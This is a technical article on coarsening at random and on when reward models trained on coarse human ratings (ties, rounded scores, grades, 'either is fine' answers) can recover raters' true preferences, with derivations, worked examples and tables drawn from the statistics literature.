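# Coarsening at random and human ratings: when a reward model can recover preferences from coarse labels

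## Rounded, graded and set-valued ratings in reward modelling

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people would judge to be better. Language model developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward models as proxies for what the designer wants. Developers usually fit the proxy to human ratings, so its accuracy depends on how much information the ratings carry.

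Human ratings are often less precise than the judgements behind them. Raters round their scores, pick from a handful of grades, declare ties, or accept several answers at once. Each of these reports is a coarse label, which narrows the rater's exact judgement to a set of values without identifying which one it is.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In one pair from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. Response A is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and response B is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The rater chose A.

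To turn many such choices into a reward, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train the whole on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

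Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is $1/(1 + 0.368)$, or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to maximise the probability of the recorded choices, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs. This penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1 and 1.31 when it is lower by 1.

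Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model as "an absolute measurement device". NVIDIA still used this formula for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training a reward model on human comparisons starting from an open model with 72 billion parameters. In *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

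In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the usual account of why raters disagree. Every response has a fixed reward, and each annotator adds a private bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula, and 73% is the share of annotators who would pick A. On this account even a plain "A is better" is a coarse label, because it records only the sign of the difference between an annotator's two totals, not its size.

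### The forms a coarse label takes

If asked for exact scores, a rater of the running-routine pair might give A 74 and B 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer can receive this judgement in at least five forms.

| Form | The rater's report | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Score rounded to tens | A 70, B 70 | Each score may lie anywhere from 65 up to 75 |
| Five-point grade | A 4, B 4 | Each score may lie anywhere from 60 up to 80, if the rater divides the scale evenly |
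| Graded comparison | A slightly better | How far A leads, short of the point where the rater would say "better" |
| Tie | About the same | Which response leads, if the gap is small |
| Response set | Either answer is fine | Which one the rater would pick if forced |

Rounding is harder to undo than it looks in the table, because a score of 70 may be exact rather than rounded. Statisticians call the resulting pile-up of answers at round numbers heaping. Søren Feodor Nielsen illustrates it with smokers, some of whom report cigarettes and others packs. With twenty cigarettes to a pack, an answer of 40 may be a careful count or a rough "two packs", and we can't tell which from the number alone.

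Raters may divide a five-point scale in different places. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which comes with a set of human ratings of simulated robots, cautions that comparing raw ratings between annotators may be inappropriate for this reason. Grades also hide differences that raters can see. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had raters grade two responses separately on a five-point scale and then compare them. When both responses had the same helpfulness grade, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

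Some of that 45.5% may be an artefact, though. Raters had no "equally good" option and were instructed to prefer the shorter response when two were tied in every other respect. A "slightly better" rating in this dataset can therefore mean either a small difference in quality or a tie broken by length.

"Slightly better" is an ordinal label, one from an ordered list that might continue with "better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models such labels with thresholds, the points on the scale of reward differences at which a rater moves from one label to the next. The number of labels is a design choice. Lambert contrasts a five-point comparison scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which has no tie because the number of points is even. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, almost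 everyone reduces the labels to chosen and rejected before training the reward model, although researchers have proposed several loss functions that keep the grades.

A tie can mean that a rater finds the responses about equal or is unsure which is better, and the middle label in the scheme that Afsharrad and colleagues use covers both. The responses in the running-routine pair seem about equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites results from ten reward models trained on the same dataset, which scored A higher by 0.0027 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Under Bradley-Terry, that difference corresponds to a 50.07% preference for A, but the rater still had to choose one. Forbidding ties doesn't eliminate them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the samples averaged out to roughly zero across raters, and the team dropped these before training.

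A rater who says "either answer is fine" is not necessarily reporting a tie. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced choice, in which the rater must pick exactly one option, from response-set elicitation, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. A rater might think B is better if friendliness counts and A is better if getting to the point counts. Both verdicts are then reasonable because the question has more than one sensible reading, not because the gap between the answers is small. The correct verdict depends on which reading the developer meant.

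### Judgement, label and mechanism

All five forms involve an exact judgement, a coarse label and a coarsening mechanism. The exact judgement is what the rater would report with unlimited precision, here 74 and 71. The coarse label is the set the rater reports, such as "from 65 up to 75". The coarsening mechanism is the probability of each label given each exact judgement. A rater whose exact judgement is 74 might write "74" three times in ten and "70" the other seven, while another rater with the same judgement might always write "70".

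The separation comes from statistics, where Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, built one model to cover rounded, heaped, censored and missing data. Van der Burg, Böhringer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Coarsened and Missing Data by Imputation Methods*, give an example from the medical records of patients with endometrial cancer. The tumour's invasion of nearby vessels is absent, focal or substantial, but some records list it only as "present", which could be focal or substantial. *An Algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random* (2008) describes the general case: nature generates a value, a probabilistic rule then replaces it with a set that contains it, and the statistician sees only the set.

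The rule is kept separate from the set because the way a set arose can carry information that the set alone does not. *Small Vision-Language Models Are Fast Self-Checking Pointing Decision Models* (2026) provides a clear example, using models that point at places in an image. The label for an annotated point is a window of acceptable positions centred on that point. Read as a set, the window means only that the answer lies somewhere inside it. Anyone who knows how the annotators drew the window also knows that the annotated point is at its centre.

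The exact judgement behind a human rating is an idealisation, and it's unclear how well it fits real raters. Lambert's eighth lecture gives reasons to doubt it, since preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question frames the choice. Guerdan and colleagues instead try to recover the set of options that a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. On their view, a rater who could defend either verdict has no hidden favourite, so forcing a single answer distorts the rater's judgement.

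### Three meanings of "true preferences"

Recovering true preferences with a reward model can mean recovering the order of the responses, the size of the differences between their rewards, or the distribution of opinion in a population. Once raters have ties to report, a model can recover one of these without recovering the others.

Liu and colleagues use an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967 that adds ties through a parameter $\theta \geq 1$:

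$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}$$

The formula for B is the same with the two rewards swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When $\theta = 3$, two equally good responses tie half the time. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, about 48% of raters prefer A, 11% prefer B, and 41% see a tie. Suppose the tie option is removed and, as Liu and colleagues assume, raters who would have declared a tie pick at random. A then wins 68% of the comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to them estimates the reward difference as 0.77 instead of 1.

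The order of the rewards is preserved, and Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a reward model only has to identify the better response and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that equally well. This is right for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the top-scoring one.

It is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward difference matters too. The standard training objective subtracts a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A rather than B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and a difference of 0.77 by about 2,200. Retuning $\beta$ cannot fully correct this shrinkage because it is uneven. With the same $\theta$, a true difference of 4 becomes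 3.5, a much smaller proportional loss. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error always shrinks differences towards zero, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 here.

The distribution of opinion is the hardest to recover. The 41% who saw a tie are missing from the data, and very different populations could produce the 68% that remains. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula can arise from annotators who are each consistent but disagree with one another, or from annotators who agree on the rewards but choose inconsistently from one comparison to the next. Guerdan and colleagues target the distribution because some decisions depend on it. For example, a filter might remove a comment once half of the population would call it toxic.

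Whether a reward model can recover preferences from coarse labels depends on the target. In this example, it recovers the order, distorts the size and loses the distribution. Even the order depends on how raters break ties. If ties go to the shorter response, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, instead of being decided by a coin flip, and B is the shorter one, then B wins 52% of the comparisons and the fitted reward ranks it above A.

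### When vagueness depends on the judgement

The main concern with coarse labels is that a rater's decision to be vague may depend on what the rater thinks, in which case taking vague labels at face value can bias the reward. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, and that half of each group answer "either is fine". An analyst who reads that answer as only "A or B" learns nothing from it, counts 30 votes against 20, and correctly estimates that 60% prefer A. Now suppose that everyone who prefers A says so, but half of those who prefer B answer "either is fine", perhaps because A sounds more authoritative. The count becomes 60 against 20, the estimate rises to 75%, and the fitted reward difference goes from 0.41 to 1.10. Adding more raters with the same habit would not remove the bias. This case violates coarsening at random, Heitjan and Rubin's condition for ignoring how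 the labels became coarse, which requires that every exact judgement inside a reported set was equally likely to lead to that report. Heitjan's *Ignorability and Coarse Data: Some Biomedical Examples* (1993) found that failures of the condition can matter in practice, using records of heart-transplant candidates. For a patient who received a heart, doctors know only that survival without one would have lasted at least until the operation. The reanalysis found significant evidence that this cut-off was not ignorable, and it suggested a greater benefit from transplantation than earlier analyses had found.

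## Theory: when the coarsening of labels can be ignored

When coarsening at random and a milder condition on the parameters both hold, an analyst can fit a model to coarse labels without knowing why raters were vague.

### Reports as sets of values

Let $X$ be a rater's exact judgement, one value from a finite scale, and let $R$ be the report. In ordinary data the report is a value. In the model of Heitjan and Rubin it is a set of values, so observations lie in the power set of the scale, the collection of all its subsets. The reported set must contain the exact judgement, which means that raters may be vague but not wrong. The coarsening mechanism is then a list of probabilities,

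$$q(A \mid x) = P(R = A \mid X = x),$$

with one entry for each set $A$ and each value $x$ in it. For any given $x$, the entries for the sets that contain $x$ add up to 1.

Several familiar kinds of imperfect data are special cases:

- With missing data, the report is either the exact value or the whole scale. A rater who skips a comparison has reported the whole scale.
- With grouped data, everyone uses the same fixed division of the scale, so each probability is 0 or 1. Five-point grades with known cut-offs are grouped data.
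- With censored data, some reports give only a limit. If the scale stops at 10 and the rater would have gone higher, the report means "10 or more".
- With heaped data, the report is either the exact value or a block of values. For smokers who count in packs, Nielsen (2003), in *Survival analysis with coarsely observed covariates*, makes the block run from one full pack up to the next.

Grouped data are easy to analyse because the groups are fixed in advance. Heitjan and Rubin asked when an analyst may treat other coarse data as if the reported sets had also been fixed in advance.

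### The condition

A mechanism coarsens at random if, for every set $A$,

$$q(A \mid x) = q_A \quad \text{for all } x \in A.$$

Coarsening at random requires every exact judgement in a set to lead to that set with the same probability. Different sets can have very different probabilities, so raters might say "equal or better" very often and "worse or equal" almost never. But raters who privately think "equal" must say "equal or better" exactly as often as raters who privately think "better".

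The condition generalises missing at random, which Rubin introduced in 1976. Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, illustrates missing at random with two medical tests, where the doctor runs the second only if the first is positive. When the first test is negative, the report is "first negative, second unknown" with probability 1, whether the second test would have been positive or negative, so the second result is missing at random. Whether it is missing depends on the patient, but only through the first result, which the analyst can see. A rater who scores helpfulness only for responses that pass a safety check produces the same kind of data.

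With a single comparison, there is no such visible first result. Lu and Copas (2004), in *Missing at Random, Likelihood Ignorability and Model Completeness*, note that with one variable and no covariates, missing at random means that missingness is independent of the value. So "no idea" labels on one comparison meet the condition only if raters who would have said "worse", "equal" and "better" are equally likely to give them.

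### Why the mechanism drops out

The probability of seeing a report $A$ takes four lines to simplify:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(R = A) &= \sum_{x \in A} P(X = x)\, q(A \mid x) \\
&= \sum_{x \in A} P(X = x)\, q_A \\
&= q_A \sum_{x \in A} P(X = x) \\
&= q_A \, P(X \in A).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line sums over the ways the report can arise, omitting values outside $A$ because they cannot lead to it. The second line uses coarsening at random. The third takes the common factor out of the sum, and the fourth replaces the remaining sum with the probability that the judgement lies in $A$.

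Now let the distribution of judgements depend on an unknown $\theta$, which could be three population shares or the weights of a reward model. If $N$ raters independently report $A_1, \dots, A_N$, the likelihood is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} q_{A_i} \times \prod_{i=1}^{N} P_\theta(X \in A_i).$$

The product on the right is the face-value likelihood. The product on the left doesn't contain $\theta$, so any $\theta$ that maximises the face-value likelihood also maximises the whole expression. Without coarsening at random, $q(A \mid x)$ stays inside the sum and gives each value of $x$ a different weight, so the likelihood doesn't split this way.

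The argument relies on a second condition, parameter distinctness, which means that knowing $\theta$ places no restriction on the coarsening probabilities, and vice versa. Suppose an analyst knows that the proportion of raters who skip a comparison is always half the proportion who think the new response is better, although skipping doesn't depend on any individual rater's judgement. Then 250 skips among 1,000 raters are evidence that about half of them think the new response is better. The face-value likelihood leaves this evidence out, so the estimate is less precise than it could be, but it still approaches the truth as data accumulate. Violating coarsening at random is usually more serious because the error remains however many raters there are.

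### Raters who say "equal or better"

Suppose 1,000 raters compare a new response with an old one. Of these raters, 30% think the new one is worse, 20% think the two are equal, and 50% think the new one is better. Everyone who thinks "worse" says so, but some of the others say only "equal or better".

Maximizing the face-value likelihood gives "worse" its observed share, 0.3, and divides the remaining 0.7 between "equal" and "better" in the same ratio as the exact reports of those two. In effect, the analyst assumes that vague raters resemble precise ones. The table shows the results under three mechanisms.

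| Share who are vague if they think "equal" / "better" | Exact "equal" | Exact "better" | "Equal or better" | Estimated share "equal" | Estimated share "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 100 | 250 | 350 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 30% | 20 | 350 | 330 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 30% / 90% | 140 | 50 | 510 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

Only the top row satisfies coarsening at random, and its estimates are exactly right even though half of the eligible raters were vague. In the middle row, vague labels come mostly from raters who see a tie, but the analyst assigns most of these labels to "better" because most of the precise raters said "better". The 1967 tie model that Liu and colleagues use gives a reward difference of 0.42 from the true shares and 0.76 from the estimated shares.

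In the bottom row, even the order of the estimates is wrong. More raters think the new response is better than think it is worse, but the estimates are 0.18 for "better" and 0.30 for "worse". This could happen if raters were reluctant to commit to praise. No one could detect the error from the labels alone, because in every row some mechanism that coarsens at random would produce the same counts.

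Discarding the vague labels can distort the estimated shares. In the top row, where face-value estimation works perfectly, it would leave 650 precise reports, of which 46% are "worse" and 38% are "better". Coarsening at random justifies taking a vague label at face value, but not dropping it unless it covers the whole scale, like "no idea". Under the condition, such a label contributes a factor of 1 to the face-value likelihood, so dropping it doesn't change the estimated shares.

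Nielsen used a simulation with the same structure to measure how much efficiency is lost by discarding coarse records. A covariate took the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and half of the 2s and 3s were recorded only as "2 or 3". The task was to estimate the covariate's effect on survival time. An estimator that dropped the coarse records, a third of the total, was 64% as efficient as one that kept them. The estimator that kept them was 97.6% as efficient as one using fully exact data. The survival times helped distinguish the 2s from the 3s, so keeping coarse ratings would help less without a similarly informative variable.

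### What a report teaches

Coarsening at random can also be put as a rule for updating beliefs. It holds exactly when, for every reported set $A$ and every $x$ in it,

$$P(X = x \mid R = A) = P(X = x \mid X \in A).$$

The left side is what someone should believe after hearing the report $A$, and the right side is what they should believe after learning only that the judgement lies in $A$. In the middle row of the table, 180 of the 330 raters (55%) who said "equal or better" thought "equal". Among all raters who thought either "equal" or "better", 29% thought "equal".

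The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known case where the two sides differ. A prize is behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Conditioning only on the fact that the prize is behind door 1 or door 2 gives each door a probability of 1/2. But the host never opens the contestant's door or the winning door. If the prize is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other doors and opens door 3 half the time. If the prize is behind door 2, the host must open door 3. The probability of the report "door 1 or door 2" therefore depends on where the prize is, which violates coarsening at random. Weighting doors 1 and 2 by these probabilities, 1/2 and 1, gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so the contestant should switch.

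In Jaeger's variant, the contestant has settled on door 1 but hasn't announced it when the host opens door 3, choosing at random between the two doors without the prize. The host opens door 3 with probability 1/2 whether the prize is behind door 1 or door 2, so coarsening at random holds for this report. The prize is then equally likely to be behind either door, and switching gains nothing. The contestant sees the same open door in both versions, and only the host's procedure differs.

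Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, prove a more general result behind the puzzle. If only two reports are possible, both occur, and they overlap, then coarsening at random cannot hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. For example, suppose a rating form offers only "equal or better" and "worse or equal". Raters who think "better" must always choose "equal or better", so the condition requires raters who think "equal" to always choose it too. But raters who think "worse" must always choose "worse or equal", so the condition also requires raters who think "equal" to always choose that option, which is impossible if they always choose the first.

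A forced choice has this structure if the analyst reads a vote for a response as "at least as good". With the true shares above and ties decided by coin flips, the new response gets 600 votes and the old one 400. The face-value likelihood is

$$P(\text{equal or better})^{600} \times P(\text{worse or equal})^{400}.$$

It reaches its largest possible value, 1, if every rater thinks the two responses are equal. Any other split of votes would lead to the same absurd result. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids this by leaving out ties, but it shrinks the reward differences when some raters do see ties.

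### Weak and strong versions

The definition does not specify how to treat judgements that nobody holds. *Ignorability for Categorical Data* (Jaeger, 2005) therefore distinguishes weak from strong coarsening at random. The weak version requires equal probabilities only for values that occur in the population, while the strong version requires them for every value in the set, including those with probability zero. The updating rule is equivalent to the weak version.

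One of Jaeger's examples, put in terms of ratings, shows why this matters. A third of raters report "worse or equal", a third "equal or better" and a third "no idea". One explanation is that everyone thinks "equal" and picks evenly among the three reports. Another is that half think "worse" and half think "better", and each rater gives the two-value report that includes their judgement two-thirds of the time and "no idea" otherwise. Both explanations fit the data exactly and satisfy the weak version. In the second, each two-value report includes only one judgement that anyone holds, so there is nothing to compare.

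The face-value likelihood nevertheless favours the first explanation. With one report of each kind, it is $1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$ if everyone thinks "equal", and $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 1 = \frac{1}{4}$ if nobody does. The strong version also favours the first explanation, because it rules out the second. Under the second, a hypothetical rater who thought "equal" would have to give the three reports with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to more than 1.

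If strong coarsening at random is the only assumption about the mechanism, it implies parameter distinctness. The face-value likelihood then ranks any two values of $\theta$ correctly, whatever the model of the judgements. Weak coarsening at random guarantees less because the set of allowed mechanisms depends on which judgements occur. If the model does not restrict the population shares, maximising the face-value likelihood still maximises the full likelihood, although the full likelihood may have other maxima, as in the example.

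Even this can fail for models that do restrict the shares. Jaeger fits a two-parameter model to thirteen observations and gets face-value estimates of about 0.85 and 0.64, while the full likelihood under the weak version is highest at about 0.69 and 1. Assuming the strong version would justify using the face-value estimates, but they still wouldn't be trustworthy, because Jaeger shows that when the estimates diverge like this, the data contradict the strong version.

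Although reward models restrict the shares, the weak version is enough for them if every distribution in the model gives every judgement a positive probability, because there are then no unheld judgements to exempt. Bradley-Terry meets this condition whenever rewards are finite, and so does its extension with ties if the tie parameter is above 1.

Versions of the condition also differ in which reports they cover. Jaeger's 2011 paper points out that the original definitions apply only to the reports in the observed dataset, which suits Bayesian inference. Frequentist claims, such as the coverage of a confidence interval, also concern datasets that could have arisen but didn't, so they need the condition to hold for every possible report. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) reviews the separate conditions for likelihood-based, Bayesian and frequentist inference and gives a formal argument for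 relaxing the frequentist ones when the analyst computes precision from the observed information.

### Vagueness that depends on the prompt or the rater

Taken literally, the condition looks hopeless for real raters, who are surely vaguer about some prompts than others. But it only has to hold among cases that the model treats as alike. If $z$ stands for everything the model conditions on, such as the prompt, the two responses or the rater's identity, the requirement becomes

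$$P(R = A \mid X = x, Z = z) = q_A(z) \quad \text{for all } x \in A.$$

The probability of a vague label can depend on $z$ in any way, but for a fixed $z$ it must be the same for every judgement in the reported set.

Suppose half of the comparisons involve factual prompts and half involve creative ones. On both kinds, 30% of raters think the new response is worse. On factual prompts, 35% think it is equal and 35% better; on creative prompts, 5% think it is equal and 65% better. Raters who don't think it is worse say "equal or better" 80% of the time on factual prompts and 20% of the time on creative ones, whatever their exact judgement. Fitting each kind of prompt separately recovers all of these shares, which average to 20% for "equal" and 50% for "better", but pooling the prompts gives estimates of 11% and 59%. In the pooled data, vagueness depends on the judgement because ties are more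 common on factual prompts, where raters are also vaguer.

A reward model takes the prompt and the response as input, so in principle it handles this kind of dependence. But its input usually doesn't include the rater's identity. If some raters both see more ties and hedge more often, the condition may hold for each rater but fail for the pooled data used to train the reward model.

Survey data show the same distinction. In *Reliable inference in categorical regression analysis for non-randomly coarsened observations*, Plass, Cattaneo and colleagues study German survey respondents who declined to state their exact income and were then asked whether it was below €1,000. Of the 877 people in the data, 40% of those without the Abitur (the university entrance certificate) didn't answer this question either, compared with 33% of those who had it. That difference is harmless if the model includes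 education. It would be a problem if, among people with the same education and age, willingness to answer depended on income. In related work on the same survey, Plass, Cattaneo and colleagues consider the condition doubtful because experience shows that missing and coarse answers are more common in particular income groups.

Researchers who evaluate language models already rely on the conditional version. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank models from human comparisons in which a tie can be one of the labels. Many pairs of models have no label for a given prompt, and the method assumes that labels are missing at random given the prompt. This means that the probability of each verdict on a prompt is the same whether or not anyone collected it. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) makes a similar assumption for a budget divided between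 exact labels and preferences, with selection probabilities that depend on the covariates and the AI outputs. The preference there is a known function of the true outcome and two AI-generated ones, so it is grouped data and its coarseness can be ignored.

The assumption is most plausible when researchers choose what to label, since they can make it true by design by basing the choice on the prompt alone. Frauen and colleagues derive the choice that gives the narrowest confidence intervals for a given budget. But a rater who skips a hard comparison or falls back on "equal or better" has often already formed an opinion. Their choice may depend on that opinion, and the researchers' sampling plan can't prevent this.

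### Whether anything weaker would do

The mechanism can be ignored if the coarsening is at random and the parameters are distinct. Lu and Copas ask when this condition is also necessary. Their answer depends on whether the model of the judgements is complete. A model is complete if every function of the judgement that averages to zero under all distributions in the model is itself zero, except possibly on a set of values with probability zero.

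The proof is short. If the mechanism is ignorable for every $\theta$, then for each set $A$ there is a constant $w_A$ such that

$$\sum_{x \in A} P_\theta(X = x)\,\bigl[q(A \mid x) - w_A\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

If we set the bracket to zero outside $A$, it is a function of the judgement that averages to zero under every distribution in the model. If the model is complete, the bracket must then be zero for every $x$ in $A$, so coarsening at random holds. The result still holds with fully observed covariates if the model is complete for almost every covariate value.

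A model that allows any shares of "worse", "equal" and "better" is complete, so no mechanism that breaks the condition is ignorable, including the 90%/30% mechanism in the table.

Some common models, including normal linear models, are not complete. In one of Lu and Copas's examples, two scores follow a normal distribution with means $\theta$ and $\theta/2$, variances of 1 and a correlation of 1/2. Given the first score $y_1$, the second is centred on $y_1/2$ whatever $\theta$ is, so it adds no information about $\theta$. Raters could withhold the second score for any reason, even because of its value, without affecting the likelihood for $\theta$. This holds only if the model is right about how the scores are related.

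Violations of the condition can also cancel out. Nielsen gives an example with four equally common values and four possible reports, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. Someone whose value is 1 reports {1,2} two-thirds of the time, and someone whose value is 2 reports it one-third of the time, with similar imbalances for the other sets. The condition fails for every report, but each report still occurs a quarter of the time, as it would if everyone chose between their two possible sets by tossing a coin. If the values were not equally common, the frequencies would generally not match.

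*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) develops this idea for missing data. Each pattern of missing answers has a probability given only the answers visible in it. The paper's condition is that, for every possible full set of answers, these probabilities add up to 1 across all patterns. This is strictly weaker than missing at random, but maximising the face-value likelihood still leads to the right parameters in large samples if the model is correct and the observed data can identify them.

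Their example has three independent yes-or-no questions, each with evenly split answers. A third of respondents answer everything. Those whose third answer would be "yes" skip only the third question half the time, and skip both the second and third a sixth of the time. These proportions are reversed for those whose third answer would be "no". The third answer is therefore missing two-thirds of the time in either case, and the data look exactly as they would if missingness were unrelated to the answers.

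This doesn't contradict Lu and Copas, who require the mechanism to drop out of the likelihood for every parameter value in the model. Morikawa and colleagues require only that the observed data have the same distribution as under some missing-at-random mechanism with the same population of answers. They prove that such a mechanism exists exactly when their condition holds, so methods designed for data missing at random remain valid for population quantities that the observed data can identify.

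The weaker condition isn't enough to infer an individual respondent's missing answers. Among those who skip only the third question, 75% would have answered "yes", but filling in their answers from the population model would give 50%. A developer who wants only the population's shares might be able to rely on violations of coarsening at random cancelling out, but interpreting a particular vague label requires coarsening at random itself, because the updating rule is valid exactly when that condition holds.

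## Theory: which rating habits satisfy the condition, and whether data can show a violation

Nobody observes coarsening probabilities directly, so the practical way to judge whether coarsening at random (CAR) holds is to examine how raters choose their labels. Some rating habits satisfy CAR whatever raters think of the responses, and even sincere raters can have habits that violate it.

| Habit | Example | CAR? | Reason |
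|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buckets | Five grades with known cut-offs | Always | The buckets never overlap |
| Skipping by rule | No helpfulness score if the response is unsafe | Always | The rule amounts to fixed buckets |
| Varying grid, recorded | Some raters score in tens, others in ones, and the analyst knows which | Yes, if the grid is independent of the score | Each grid is a set of fixed buckets |
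| Varying grid, unrecorded | "50" may be exact or rounded | No | A true 50 leads to "50" more often than a true 47 does |
| Give or take one | "3, plus or minus 1" | No | Only a rater at 3 gives this label |
| Tie with fixed limits | Everyone with a gap below a known limit says "too close" | Yes | "Too close" is a bucket of its own |
| Hedging near a tie | "Can't decide" becomes likelier as the gap narrows | No, if the label could cover any gap | Small gaps lead to the label more often |
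| Ruling out a loser by coin flip | "The best is A or B", where the rater knows which | Yes, if the coin is fair | Each candidate leads to the label half the time |

### Grids, recorded and unrecorded

Fixed buckets produce grouped data, which always satisfy CAR. Grünwald and Halpern prove that only labels that never overlap guarantee CAR. If two available labels overlap, some way of choosing between them violates it.

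Partitions can be hard to recognise. If raters score helpfulness only for responses that pass a safety check, the possible reports are "unsafe", "safe and unhelpful" and "safe and helpful". These don't overlap, so they form a partition. Yet, as Jaeger points out for data of this kind, the missing scores are not "missing completely at random" in the usual sense.

Raters may also use different partitions. *Learning and Reasoning With Incomplete Data* (Jaeger, 2010) gives a version of the smoking example in which some forms record cigarettes and others record packs. The data are coarsened at random if the choice of unit doesn't depend on how much a person smokes. This case is called coarsening completely at random (CCAR): the partition is independent of the exact value, and the two together determine the label. If 30% of raters score in tens and 70% in ones, whatever their exact scores, then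 raters at 47 and 52 both report the block from 45 to 54 with probability 0.3. The condition would fail if heavy smokers were more likely to count in packs, or if raters were more likely to score in tens when they liked a response.

The analyst also has to know which grid produced each label. Suppose true scores are whole numbers, all equally common, and half of the raters round to the nearest ten. A rater whose true score is 50 writes "50" whether or not they round. A rater at 47 writes "50" only if they round. Within the block from 45 to 54, the label "50" therefore has probability 1 at the value 50 and probability 1/2 at each of the other nine values, so

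$$P(\text{true score is } 50 \mid \text{"50"}) = \frac{1}{1 + 9 \times \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%.$$

Reading the label at face value, as "somewhere from 45 to 54", gives 10%. The choice of grid was independent of the score, but the written label doesn't show which grid was used.

The error grows if the analyst also has to estimate how common each score is. In this block, 55% of raters write "50" and 5% write each of the other nine numbers. A "50", read as "somewhere in the block", is equally likely however the block's probability is divided among its scores, while the exact labels are most likely if the other nine scores have all of it. Maximising the face-value likelihood therefore gives each of those nine scores a ninth of the block's probability, which implies that nobody's true score is 50. Nielsen avoids the problem by representing an exact 40 and a rounded 40 as different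 sets, but this requires data that let an analyst tell them apart.

A quick way to detect unrecorded rounding and several other faulty designs is to list, for each possible judgement, the labels that someone holding it might give. Jaeger shows that CAR is impossible if one judgement's list is strictly contained in another's, provided that people hold both judgements. CAR requires the shared labels to have the same probabilities under both judgements. Those probabilities add up to 1 on the shorter list, so the extra labels on the longer list would have probability 0, even though raters might give them. Unrecorded rounding fails this check because a rater at 50 can write only "50", while a rater at 47 can write "47" or "50". A form that offers "worse", "better" and "equal or better" also fails, because raters who think "equal" can choose only "equal or better", while raters who think "better"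 can choose "better" or "equal or better".

### Labels that follow the judgement

A rater who says "3, give or take 1" appears to be reporting the set from 2 to 4. If the analyst treats the label as that set, it violates CAR, because a rater whose judgement was 2 would have said "2, give or take 1". Jaeger warns against this case because it looks like an ordinary imprecise sensor. The analyst can avoid the problem by recording the centre, which is the rater's exact judgement.

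Whether hedging near a tie does harm depends on how the analyst reads the label. If every rater says "too close to call" when the gap is below a known limit and names a winner when it is above, the label is another category, covering all gaps below the limit. Raters may have different limits, as long as the analyst knows them and they don't depend on the judgement.

Suppose the label is "can't decide" and the analyst treats it as consistent with every possible judgement. Of 100 raters, 20 think A is much better, 30 think A is slightly better, 30 think B is slightly better and 20 think B is much better. Raters with a strong preference state it 95% of the time, and raters with a slight one state it 40% of the time, so the four groups state 19, 12, 12 and 19 preferences. The face-value estimate puts 31% of raters in each "much better" group, but the true share is 20%. The estimated preferences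 are therefore too strong, although the two responses still rate equally because A's and B's supporters choose "can't decide" at the same rates.

### Procedures that generate the condition

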